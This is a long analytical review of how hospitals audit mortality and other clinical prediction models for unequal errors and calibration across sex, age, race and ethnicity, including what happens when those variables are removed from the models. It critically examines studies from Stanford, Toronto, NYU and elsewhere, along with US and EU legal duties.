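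The O/E ratios are hard to interpret because the "observed" events are doctors' opinions. A doctor may not be surprised by the death of a patient who had a one-in-three chance of dying, so even a perfectly calibrated model could seem to predict too few deaths. In an earlier group of 5,965 Stanford patients with known outcomes, 24% died within 12 months, yet doctors gave a positive label to 44% of the general medical patients in the audit. If 24% of those patients also died, the Stanford model's average prediction of about 29% was too high rather than too low, while the Epic model's average of about 17% would still have been too low. The comparison was even less exact in primary care, where the model predicted deaths within one year but the doctors were considering a two-year period.

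### Subgroup findings at Stanford

The audit found no differences in performance or calibration between the sexes, but it did find differences between age groups. In primary care, the Epic model flagged only 10% of positively labelled patients aged 61 to 70 and 7% of those aged 71 to 80, compared with 37% overall. In general medicine, the Stanford model wrongly flagged 43% of negatively labelled patients aged 71 to 80, compared with 13% overall. These figures are rough. For example, the primary care sample had only 68 positive labels across all age groups.

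Lu and colleagues put the most emphasis on the Epic model's results for cancer patients recorded as Hispanic or Latino with race "Other". The model flagged 2 of the 22 positive cases in this group, and none of the 13 among men. An audit by sex alone or ethnicity alone would not have shown that it missed every positive case among these men.

But 13 cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The team calculated its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which doesn't work here because every resample of 13 missed cases has a sensitivity of 0%. An exact method gives an interval of 0% to 25%, with an upper limit just below the overall sensitivity of 27%. Some patients returned to hospital and were counted more than once, so the 13 cases may represent fewer than 13 men. The audit also compared dozens of subgroups, some of which would differ by chance.

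It is also unclear whether the model or the doctors were wrong about these patients. Lu and colleagues lean towards thinking the model was wrong, because the doctors gave positive labels at similar rates across ethnic groups in this setting. That is reasonable, but only knowing whether the patients survived could settle the question.

The demographic records also had problems. Race and ethnicity in hospital records often differ from what patients report, and a category such as "Other" groups people who have little in common. Even the sex variable came from a column labelled gender. The visit records showed two primary care providers with hundreds of visits in a single day, which clinicians on the team recognised as an error.

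After the presentations, all ten survey respondents said that subgroup performance would affect the decision to use a model. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data. But the respondents were the paper's co-authors, so the survey is weak evidence that audits change what hospitals do.

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, while answering the surprise question and recording the answers took only nine. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would need about 75 hours, which is little time for a model that affects thousands of patients.

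The surprise question saved less time than it might seem, because most of a year had passed by the time the audit ended. A hospital that stores its models' predictions could instead audit last year's patients by looking up who died. This would take no longer and would avoid judging a model against clinicians' opinions.

Local audits matter partly because vendors may not publish results by patient group. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, although Epic did not report its performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) tested the index at eight Midwestern hospitals. Measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and 19% worse for people who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. These results concern race and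 ethnicity, and Epic may have changed the model since.

### An audit of CHARTwatch in use

The Stanford team examined predictions, but once a model is in use, a hospital can also examine what happens to patients after an alert. Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) did this for the Toronto warning system in *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*. They compared patients admitted between late 2020 and mid-2022, when the system was live, with patients from an earlier period. They calculated the earlier patients' risk scores retrospectively to compare high-risk patients with and without alerts.

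Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag, did not differ meaningfully by sex but was lower among the oldest patients, as often happens when a model applies one threshold to all ages.

Deaths in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, but no change within a subgroup was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a fall of this size takes about 11,000 admissions before the change and as many after it, in each subgroup. The main study of the system's effects had 13,649 general medicine admissions in total, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The subgroups were therefore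 probably too small to show clear effects, so the results don't establish that every group benefited equally or that any group failed to benefit.

Changes in care were easier to detect. Staff recorded vital signs more often in all groups and prescribed more antibiotics. The share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether to attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Colacci and colleagues had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts, so they can't say whether the alerts caused this. They also lacked reliable records of race, language or gender identity, and had too few deaths and transfers to study combinations of characteristics.

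### Monitoring without waiting for outcomes

An audit describes a model at one time, but patients, tests and treatments change. Monthly audits would be ideal, but the hospital has to wait to learn which patients die. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to look for problems earlier. Its model used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

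The monitoring method compares the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones, using a moving 14-day window, so it does not require outcome data. If the two sets of predictions differ by more than chance would explain, the system raises an alarm.

In tests on past records, the method found changes after one hospital altered how often it ordered two blood tests, one for heart strain and one for clotting. It found no change when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. It also found no change for the Covid-19 pandemic as a whole, but the moving window found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

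Some of these changes coincided with worse predictions. After the change in heart-strain tests, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones lowered AUROC by 0.05 among patients aged 65 and over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have thought the model predicted better for them after the move.

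The researchers also tried adding diagnosis codes to the model. This improved overall performance but widened the gaps between patients with different diagnoses, which the team considered when choosing its inputs. Adding patients' existing illnesses did not upset the balance between groups.

This kind of monitoring misses changes in outcomes that don't affect the model's predictions. If a hospital began treating women's heart attacks later, more women with the same test results would die, but the predictions would stay the same and no alarm would sound. The hospital also can't tell from an alarm which group is worse off. Monitoring predictions can show when to repeat an audit, but the audit still requires outcomes for each group.

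Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule, and worked best with the previous 60 days of data. But few young patients die in a 60-day period, so an update could make predictions for them worse. A hospital should therefore repeat its subgroup audit after each update. The study only simulated deployment, using records that end in August 2020. The researchers note that regulators had not clearly defined which parts of such a model may change after authorisation.

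### Uneven recording of the Glasgow Coma Scale

Sometimes a model treats patients differently depending on where they receive care. In *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied models for comparing intensive care units. An important input is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores consciousness from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (fully responsive). Staff can't properly assess a heavily sedated patient and should record that the score is unavailable, but some units enter 3 and others enter 15.

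A model that receives a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 3 treats the patient as comatose and predicts a higher risk of death, which can improve the unit's rating. Suppose a unit has 30 deaths and 30 expected deaths, and its staff enter 3 for 20 sedated patients. If this raises each of those patients' predicted risk from 10% to 25%, expected deaths rise to 33 and the standardised mortality ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.91, even though the number of deaths is unchanged.

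The researchers grouped units by how often they recorded a score of 3 and compared an older model with a new one designed to handle inconsistent recording. The error rates below are for a threshold of 5%.

| Units' use of a score of 3 | False negative rate, old model | False negative rate, new model | False positive rate, old model | False positive rate, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% of units | 8% | 11% | 36% | 18% |
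| Middle 90% | 14% | 15% | 28% | 17% |
| Lowest 5% | 31% | 28% | 15% | 10% |

The new model halved the false positive rate in the units that recorded 3 most often. But it still missed 28% of deaths in the units that recorded 3 least often, compared with 11% in those that recorded it most often. Van Schaik and colleagues emphasise the first result, but the second deserves as much attention. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences between patients, because units that record more 3s may also admit more comatose patients. The study had no independent measure of consciousness to distinguish these differences from differences in recording practice. It also reports error rates rather than O/E ratios for the groups of units, although units' ratings depend on expected deaths.

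An audit limited to sex and race would have missed this problem. The new model's AUROC was 0.922 for women and 0.925 for other patients, and it varied little by race. By admission diagnosis, it ranged from 0.82 after cardiac arrest to 0.96 for a dangerous complication of diabetes. Hospitals should therefore also check for differences in recording and diagnosis, particularly if sedation or test ordering varies with patients' age.

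### Testing the audit methods themselves

With real patients, nobody knows the true size or cause of a gap, so it is hard to tell whether an audit is right. *KAISEN* (July 2026) therefore tests audit methods on synthetic data, in which the researchers create the gaps. It simulates 16 prediction tasks, including death in hospital, with 12,000 patients each, and generates every task three times with different random numbers, giving 48 runs. The models did not receive the 15 audited patient characteristics, such as age, sex and insurance, but their inputs carried information about them.

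Whether the audit detected a gap depended on the number of cases in the smallest group as well as on the gap's size. The paper estimates the smallest gap in error rates that a test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(0.42 ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group, and the 0.42 comes from assuming a rate of 30%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 16 tasks.

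| Characteristic | Gap in error rates | Cases in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.51 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but reached significance less often, because one racial group had only nine cases. The formula is a rough guide, since the race gap was often significant even when it was well below the formula's limit. The age result is the most useful warning for mortality models, because the audit never found a significant age gap but could not reliably have detected one smaller than 33 percentage points. *KAISEN* rightly calls this comparison underpowered and does not conclude that the models treated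 all ages alike.

For the 13 Hispanic men at Stanford, the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 50 percentage points. An audit would need roughly 1,300 deaths in each group to detect a gap of five points, about the size of the racial gap in the Penn palliative care model. At a 10% death rate, that means 13,000 patients per group, so one year of data from most hospitals would reveal only large gaps.

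The researchers also tested two ways to reduce gaps between insurance groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Recalibrating separately for each group improved calibration in 33 runs, but it reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 and increased it in 28. A hospital that recalibrates should therefore recheck error rates.

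The perfect record of separate thresholds is less impressive because the procedure searched for the thresholds that made the gap smallest. Its main safeguard required overall accuracy to stay at or above 96% of its original level. This is a weak safeguard when deaths are rare, because a model that flagged nobody could meet the requirement and would have no gap. A hospital should limit the number of missed deaths instead.

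Auditors can also look for the cause of a gap between groups by replacing suspected proxies in one group's records with typical values from another group and measuring how much the predictions change. When researchers supplied the right proxies and only one cause was present, this method classified all 144 test cases correctly. When they supplied unrelated variables, it identified the true cause in none of 48 cases. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to errors in the recorded outcomes in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that the test had failed, so a finding of no material disparity is weak evidence unless the auditor can justify the list of proxies.

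*KAISEN* also tested an alarm for gaps that widen over time. After each batch of 1,200 patients, the method updates a running total:

new total = old total + (current gap − usual gap) − 0.005

with a minimum of zero. Suppose the usual gap is 0.20 and rises to 0.30. Each batch then adds 0.095, and with an alarm limit of 0.31, about the average in the tests, the alarm sounds after the fourth batch. By then the model has scored 4,800 patients, more than a year's admissions for a ward that takes 4,000 a year.

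At this setting the method detected 40 of 48 changes and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A limit that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another, even if both use the same model.

Synthetic data can't show how large the gaps are in real hospitals or which patients they affect. Insurance produced larger gaps than sex because the researchers built the simulation that way. Real records also contain missing characteristics, miscoded outcomes and several causes of error at once. When the simulation combined two causes, the explanatory method could identify only one. A method that fails on clean data with a known answer is unlikely to do better on a ward, so failures in simulation are more informative than successes, which still have to be confirmed on real patients.

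### Legal duties and reporting guidelines

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits hospitals that receive federal funds from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not prescribe a statistical test or set a maximum gap between groups. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so a model that uses neither age nor sex could fall outside it even if other variables revealed both, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

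The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on developers. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The instructions they provide must state, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups, and hospitals must monitor the system in use. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date.

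Reporting guidelines call for more detail than either law, but they are not binding in themselves. Lu and colleagues counted at least 15 of them by 2022. Developers often left out commonly requested items, including tests on outside data, confidence intervals, calibration plots and subgroup results. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of prediction models, recommends that researchers report performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals and describe anything they did to make the model fairer.

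A study can follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline and still not give a hospital the numbers it needs. Subasri and colleagues followed it, but they judged fairness by AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve rather than by error rates at the threshold a ward uses.

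## What happens when sex, age and discharge variables are removed

Auditors who suspect that a variable is causing errors can retrain the model without it. Removal can have three aims. The first is to stop leakage, for example by dropping a diagnosis code that coders add after a patient dies. The second is to stop the model from giving different predictions for two patients who differ only in sex or age. The third is to equalise errors, so that the model misses the same share of deaths among women as among men. Removing a variable can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

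Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have identical records apart from sex, and 8% of the women and 12% of the men die. The table compares a model that includes sex with one that doesn't, at a threshold of 10%.

| | Women, sex included | Men, sex included | Women, sex removed | Men, sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Actual deaths | 80 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| O/E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
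| Patients flagged | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths missed | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without sex as an input, the model gives the same risk to patients who differ only in sex, and its error rates are the same for both sexes. But its predicted risks are too high for women and too low for men. To catch the 80 deaths among women, it also flags 920 women who survive. That is 11.5 false alarms per death, more than the nine that a 10% threshold allows.

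The example assumes that nothing else in the records reveals sex. Liao and Voldman used probes to recover both sex and age from ordinary intensive care measurements, so removing these variables will often change a real model less than in the example.

### Removing information that arrives too late

The case for removal is strongest when a variable leaks the outcome, because that information doesn't exist yet when ward staff need the prediction. In the experiments described earlier, dropping late codes, late test results or length of stay lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07. No ward would have had the higher AUROC in practice, so the fall is not a reason to keep these variables.

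Whether a variable should be removed depends on when it was recorded rather than on its type. At admission, the NYU model predicts death from the previous year's records, up to the day before, so Major and Aphinyanaphongs could include diagnosis codes from earlier visits without using any from the current stay. When they deleted all diagnosis codes from the test data, AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.858 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.28 to 0.24. They did not retrain the model without the codes, so these figures may overstate the loss. Even so, excluding all diagnosis codes would probably remove legitimate information about earlier illness.

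The NYU team then ran the model on new admissions for nine months. In 50 (65%) of the 77 well-timed high-risk predictions, the patient died within 60 days. This was below the hospital's 75% target, but a model that depended on leaked information would probably have done much worse.

Discharge destination can be excluded from a model's inputs and still be used to define the label. The NYU researchers counted discharge to hospice as death, because 2,504 of the 5,598 patients who went to hospice had no recorded death afterwards. Among admissions with both a hospice discharge and a recorded death, the median time from discharge to death was nine days. If the researchers had deleted the discharge field from their data entirely, many of those 2,504 dying patients would have counted as survivors.

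### Removing sex from a surgical model

Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, tested in unusual detail what happens when sex is removed. They used the records of 52,499 adults who had surgery with a breathing tube at a St. Louis hospital between 2012 and 2016. Five types of model used information known before the operation, such as earlier illnesses, blood results and the type of surgery, to predict death within 30 days. In the records, 4.2% of the men and 2.7% of the women died. The researchers gave 25 times as much weight to a missed death as to a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4% by the formula given earlier.

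They compared the average predicted risks of men and women in four ways:

1. They trained the models with sex as an input.
2. They trained the models without it.
3. They kept sex as an input but swapped each patient's recorded sex before making predictions.
4. They compared only women and men whose records were otherwise similar.

For the matched comparison, the researchers used the other variables in a logistic regression to estimate how likely each patient was to be a woman. They then paired each woman with a man who had a similar estimate.

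The gap in predicted deaths between men and women persisted or grew when Tripathi and colleagues removed or swapped recorded sex, but it shrank greatly among the matched patients. If recorded sex had driven the gap, swapping it should have narrowed or reversed the gap. They reasonably conclude that other variables linked to sex largely explain the gap. Where the gap grew, the sex input may have partly offset the effect of those variables.

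The gap persisted, so removing sex did little to make predictions independent of sex. The remaining gap doesn't make the models unfair, because men did die more often.

The matched comparison leaves out the 69% of women who had no match. Gynaecological and prostate surgery are each specific to one sex, and breast surgery is nearly always performed on women. The result therefore applies to the minority of women whose operations and risk factors resembled men's.

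Type of operation was one proxy for sex, and ideal body weight was another. A common formula gives a patient 168 cm tall an ideal weight of about 64 kg if male and 59 kg if female, so a model with both height and ideal weight can recover recorded sex exactly. Tripathi and colleagues excluded ideal body weight from the matching calculation but kept height. If their mortality models still included both height and ideal body weight, removing the sex variable removed almost no information.

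Removing sex did not equalise errors between women and men either. With sex included, the models missed about the same share of deaths in both groups but raised fewer false alarms for women. Removing it slightly narrowed the gaps in false negative rates and slightly widened those in false positive rates. Swapping sex did not change the gaps. Matching changed them a great deal, but in no consistent direction, and sometimes reversed them. Differences in patients' records therefore explained the gap in average risk better than they explained the gaps in errors.

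To see which patients benefit from a detailed model, the researchers also compared a logistic regression that used all the inputs with a basic one that used only age, sex, race and type of surgery. Patients aged 50 to 72 gained more from the extra information than other age groups, while some chest surgery patients got worse predictions from the full model than from the basic one. Sex was not among the characteristics that best separated patients who gained from those who didn't. Better information for particular ages and operations may help these patients more than removing sex from the model.

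### Sepsis scores that never included sex

A score can have unequal errors for men and women even if it doesn't use sex as an input. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied five scores that hospitals use to judge the severity of sepsis, none of which includes sex. They applied the scores to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and compared the share of deaths each score missed among men and women.

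| Score | Accuracy | Difference in false negative rate between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| SAPS II | 74% | 11.4 points |
| LODS | 74% | 7.7 points |
| SOFA | 72% | 3.5 points |
| qSOFA | 63% | 5.3 points |
| SIRS | 56% | 10.3 points |

The table gives the size of each difference but not its direction. SAPS II missed more deaths among men, so a hospital that used it to decide who needs urgent care would overlook more dying men than dying women.

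A difference in risk can produce a gap in false negative rates even when a model is perfectly calibrated, as in the invented example with ages 45 and 80, where the model missed more deaths in the lower-risk group. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such a gap exists regardless of any underlying difference in mortality, on the grounds that the false negative rate counts only patients who died. The women with sepsis may have been older or more visibly ill than the men. SAPS II gives points for age, which could have pushed more women over the threshold, but SIRS does not include age and its gap was almost as large.

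The alternative that the paper proposes keeps the two aims apart. It searches for whole-number points that minimise

weighted error rate + ρ × δ

where δ is the largest gap between groups that the score may have and ρ is how much the designer cares about that gap. The search also penalises long scores, which are harder to use at the bedside. In a separate setting, the designer can force the points for sex to be zero. The resulting score ignores a patient's sex, but its developers still need to know patients' sex to limit the gap during training.

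### When removing sex closes a gap

In a newer experiment, removing sex worked well at first. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset on 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county, all aged 50 or over, to build models that ranked people by how soon they would die. They then compared pairs of one man and one woman. The table shows how often the model gave the higher risk to the person who died first.

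| Model | Man died first | Woman died first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 80.5% | 42.6% | 37.8 points |
| Without sex | 64.1% | 62.8% | 1.3 points |
| With sex, after linking blood results to sex | 80.5% | 42.6% | 37.8 points |
| Without sex, after linking blood results to sex | 77.5% | 46.5% | 31.0 points |

When the model included sex, it ranked mixed-sex pairs of patients worse than chance if the woman died first. Removing sex almost closed the gap with pairs in which the man died first, and barely changed how the model ranked patients of the same sex.

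The reason is that an extra score for being male can't change the order of two men or of two women. It only moves men up relative to women. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this effect, which in simplified form is

P(man ranked higher, if he dies first) = Φ((*m* + *s*) ÷ *d*)

P(woman ranked higher, if she dies first) = Φ((*m* − *s*) ÷ *d*)

Here *s* is the extra score for men, *m* is the average amount by which the other variables raise the score of the person who dies first above the other person's, and *d* is the standard deviation of that amount. With *m* = 0.35 and *d* = 1, a model without the extra score ranks 64% of both kinds of pair correctly. An extra score of 0.5 raises this to 80% for pairs in which the man dies first and lowers it to 44% for pairs in which the woman does, close to the study's results. An audit that calculated ranking accuracy separately for each sex would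 have missed this change.

The researchers then made two blood protein measurements depend on sex by adding one unit to the first and subtracting one from the second for every woman. The gap in the model without sex grew to 31 points. The paper describes this as the largest gap of any model, but its results show larger gaps in two models that included sex. A third model with sex, which used a penalty that shrinks weak effects, had a gap of 26 points. Removing sex therefore still narrowed the gap a little compared with the standard model, but most of the benefit was lost.

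This artificial link was the same for every woman, so a model could exploit it more easily than most real proxies. In the original result, all the models ranked people of the same sex rather weakly, with 60% to 67% of pairs in the right order, and removing sex might have a different effect on a more accurate model. The gap is also not necessarily a flaw. If men die sooner than women with the same blood results, men's extra score may order more pairs correctly than incorrectly, though its mistakes will fall mostly on women who die early. These mistakes matter most when patients compete for a limited service, such as places in a clinic.

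### Three kinds of model with and without gender and race

Karim, Pias and colleagues tested whether the type of model affects the result in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*. Using their method, DiffImp, they trained each model four times: without demographic data, with gender, with race, and with both. The models were two neural networks built for time series (an LSTM and a transformer) and BERT, a language model older and much smaller than those now in general use. They used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU.

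Adding demographic data had no consistent effect on the share of deaths detected. In MIMIC-III, this share rose from 52% to 55% for BERT but fell from 62% to 56% for the LSTM and from 58% to 52% for the transformer. In eICU, it fell from 49% to 40% for BERT, but adding gender and race together raised it from 58% to 62% for the LSTM and from 51% to 55% for the transformer. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, barely changed.

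Gender affected predictions for women more than for men in MIMIC-III. All three models switched a larger share of women than of men from predicted death to predicted survival, although women died slightly more often. Only some of these switches were correct. The transformer correctly switched 5.1% of women and 2.7% of men.

When the LSTM received race as an input, the share of deaths it detected among Asian patients in MIMIC-III fell from 79% to 46%. But by the paper's proportions, only about a dozen Asian patients in the test set died, so the fall amounts to about four more missed deaths. Among Hispanic patients, the transformer's detection rate fell from 90% to 60%, or about three more missed deaths. The same transformer's balanced accuracy for Asian patients rose from 0.78 to 0.85 when it received race.

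The threshold may explain part of these changes. Karim and colleagues chose a new threshold for each version of each model, and it generally rose when they added demographic data. For the LSTM, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.28. Raising the threshold alone increases missed deaths. The researchers also ran each version only three times, and they acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant and that retraining alone may explain some of them. The study gives a hospital reason to test removal on its own model, but it did not test age or show that adding race or gender harms any group.

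### Removing race

The remaining comparisons all concern race, and what they found may not apply to sex or age.

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) had far more data than Karim and colleagues. They used 376,211 emergency visits in Boston to predict hospital admission rather than death. To separate the effect of race from that of retraining, they started both versions of the model from the same values, trained them on the same batches of patients and repeated the process 50 times.

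| Group | Admitted | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 0.647 | 0.654 |
| Black | 29% | 0.535 | 0.432 |
| Hispanic | 25% | 0.489 | 0.389 |
| Asian | 31% | 0.580 | 0.545 |
| Other | 30% | 0.584 | 0.552 |

Including race barely changed AUROC, which was 0.838 without it and 0.839 with it, but doubled the gap in sensitivity between white and Black patients, from 11 points to 22. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed this. When the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, the changes in predicted risk almost disappeared, which confirms that the race variable caused them.

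Among Black patients in the validation data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without it, but wrongly predicted about 774 fewer. Both versions were fairly well calibrated. On these figures alone, neither is clearly better, because including race mainly lowered Black patients' predictions, in line with their lower admission rate.

The case for removing a group variable is stronger when the label records staff decisions than when it records deaths. Doctors decide whom to admit, and if they have admitted too few Black patients in the past, a model that includes race can learn to repeat this. Licoppe and colleagues did not measure who needed admission, so they can't show that this happened. Death is a more objective label, although unequal care can affect it too.

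In *Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults*, Deardorff, Lee and colleagues (2025) predicted natural death within two years among 89,430 people in California prisons, of whom 506 died. The model performed similarly with and without race and ethnicity. The researchers left both out, partly because including them might reinforce stereotypes, but they required the model to include age and sex.

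This is a sensible reason to drop a variable, but dropping it did not make error rates equal. At a 5% threshold, the model detected 40% of deaths among Hispanic people, 49% among Black people and 51% among white people. The 11-point gap between Hispanic and white people is slightly larger than the 10 points that Deardorff and colleagues treat as acceptable, though with so few deaths it could be due to chance. The study provides little evidence about sex, because 95% of participants were men.

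At NYU, Major and Aphinyanaphongs removed race and ethnicity along with two likely proxies, religion and preferred language. AUROC was 0.872 before and 0.882 after, a difference that could be due to chance. But the gaps in both false positives and false negatives between the Brooklyn hospital and the other sites widened.

Predictions for individual patients also changed, even though overall accuracy was stable. Each version had its own threshold, set at a level where three-quarters of flagged patients die. The original model flagged 72 patients and the version without race flagged 48, but only 31 patients were on both lists. The share of women among those flagged fell from 50% to 40%, even though sex was still an input. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not retrain the original model with the same variables to see how much its list would change. Still, a hospital that removes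 a variable should check whose predictions change, including in groups defined by other variables.

### Whether more equal errors lead to better outcomes

Narrowing a gap in errors matters only if it improves what happens to patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* for a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two. The calculator recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable, if the risk is 2% or more. This evidence also concerns race, and the outcome is infection rather than death.

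The original calculator estimated a lower risk for Black children than for other children with the same symptoms. A 2022 version dropped race and added two inputs, the duration of the fever and any earlier urinary infection. The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 0.44 to 0.14. The new inputs may explain part of that drop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race. But an earlier analysis also found that removing race narrowed the gap and hardly changed the total number of infections diagnosed.

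The new version changed the catheter recommendation for many children, but the overall share with a recommendation was almost the same. Among 112 Black children in the test data, 27 gained a recommendation and seven lost one. Among 180 other children, eight gained one and 35 lost one.

To estimate the consequences, the researchers built a decision tree that follows each child from the catheter to the urine test, the antibiotics and a possible return visit. They gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and weighted each value by the probability of that outcome. The average value was 0.950 with both versions. The difference between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, which the paper reports as not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44).

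Anderson and colleagues conclude that the fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The values are based on the size of the medical bill, so they leave out pain and lasting harm from a missed infection. The reported uncertainty is also puzzling, because the change in the outcome gap is about three times its standard deviation, which would normally be significant, while the change in the sensitivity gap is only twice its standard deviation and yet has a *p*-value below 0.0001. The study gives good reason to measure outcomes, but it doesn't establish whether removing race improved them.

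The same question applies to mortality models. At the Penn hospitals, for instance, being flagged did not guarantee a palliative care consultation.

### Removing age

None of these studies tested a mortality model with and without age. Tripathi and colleagues examined sex and race, Karim and colleagues examined gender and race, and the prison and NYU researchers deliberately kept age.

The closest evidence comes from the SOFA score, which has no input for age. Hermsen and colleagues found that it greatly overpredicted deaths among the youngest patients and underpredicted them among the oldest. A model with more inputs would probably do better, because other variables would supply some of the missing information about age. The version of Al Noman and Hashem's model without sensitive attributes is less informative, because the attributes removed were ethnicity, gender and insurance.

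Insurance could act as a proxy for age, as ideal body weight does for sex. A US model that drops age but keeps Medicare coverage could raise predicted risk abruptly at 65, and it might overestimate risk for younger people with Medicare. Dementia and previous hip fractures also indicate age, but they are signs of frailty too, so removing them as well would make the predictions worse.

Removing age from a model is appealing, particularly when a hospital is rationing care, because it can stop patients who differ only in age from being treated differently. A hospital that considers it wrong to ration by age can instead keep age in the model and make a rule that age must not affect who gets treatment. Its predictions would then still be accurate enough to tell families what to expect, and it could estimate how many more patients might die because of the rule.

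### Separate models for women and men

Instead of removing the sex variable, developers can train one model on women and another on men. Each model can then give age or a blood result the weight that suits that sex. But each has fewer patients to learn from, as in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Separate models somewhat reduced the differences in errors in the surgical study, but Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, found no such benefit in Dutch primary care records. Those models predicted hospital readmission for 44,938 patients and dementia within five years for 30,985, rather than death. Separate models changed AUROC within each sex by between −0.022 and +0.004, and they increased the differences in error rates for dementia.

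A shortage of cases may explain the dementia result. Only 2.3% of patients developed dementia, which leaves fewer than 300 cases of each sex for training. Mortality models for rare deaths would have the same problem. Markus also found that switching from logistic regression to a method based on decision trees made error rates slightly more equal between the sexes and hardly changed AUROC.

Separate models for women and men may not rank the two sexes fairly against each other. Wang and colleagues tested the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which predict cardiovascular disease with a different formula for each sex, on about 20,000 US patients. The equations ranked women against other women more accurately than men against other men (0.825 versus 0.745). When they compared a woman with a man, they were right 81.5% of the time if the man fell ill first and 75.5% if the woman did.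 This six-point gap is much smaller than the one in the Minnesota mortality model, but auditing each formula separately would not reveal it.

A single model that lets some effects differ by sex is often a better compromise. For instance, the developers could estimate separate age effects for women and men, as in the Bayesian model described earlier, and keep all other effects the same for both sexes. They would then use all the deaths to estimate the shared effects.

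### Choosing what to do with the variable

Keeping age is the better default, because predicted risks are likely to be wrong without it. Whether to keep sex depends more on how the model is used. If predictions are equally good without it, leaving it out makes the model easier to explain and avoids arguments about treating men and women differently. A ward has good reason to keep it if it improves warnings, but a registry may have to leave it out to avoid hiding unequal care.

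Removing sex or age may narrow the gap in errors between groups, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on what can be inferred from the other inputs. A developer who wants equal errors should target them directly, by setting separate thresholds or limiting the gap during training, and should report any resulting increase in false alarms.

A fair test of removing these variables would train each version of the model many times, as Licoppe and colleagues did, and compare the versions with the same number of patients flagged in each. It would then compare error rates and calibration by sex and age, and count the patients who gained or lost a flag.

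Even if developers remove sex and age from the model, the hospital should keep them in its audit data. Without them, it could not check whether removing them from the model had worked. Licoppe and colleagues make the same suggestion about race, which they think may be more suitable for checking a model than for making its predictions.
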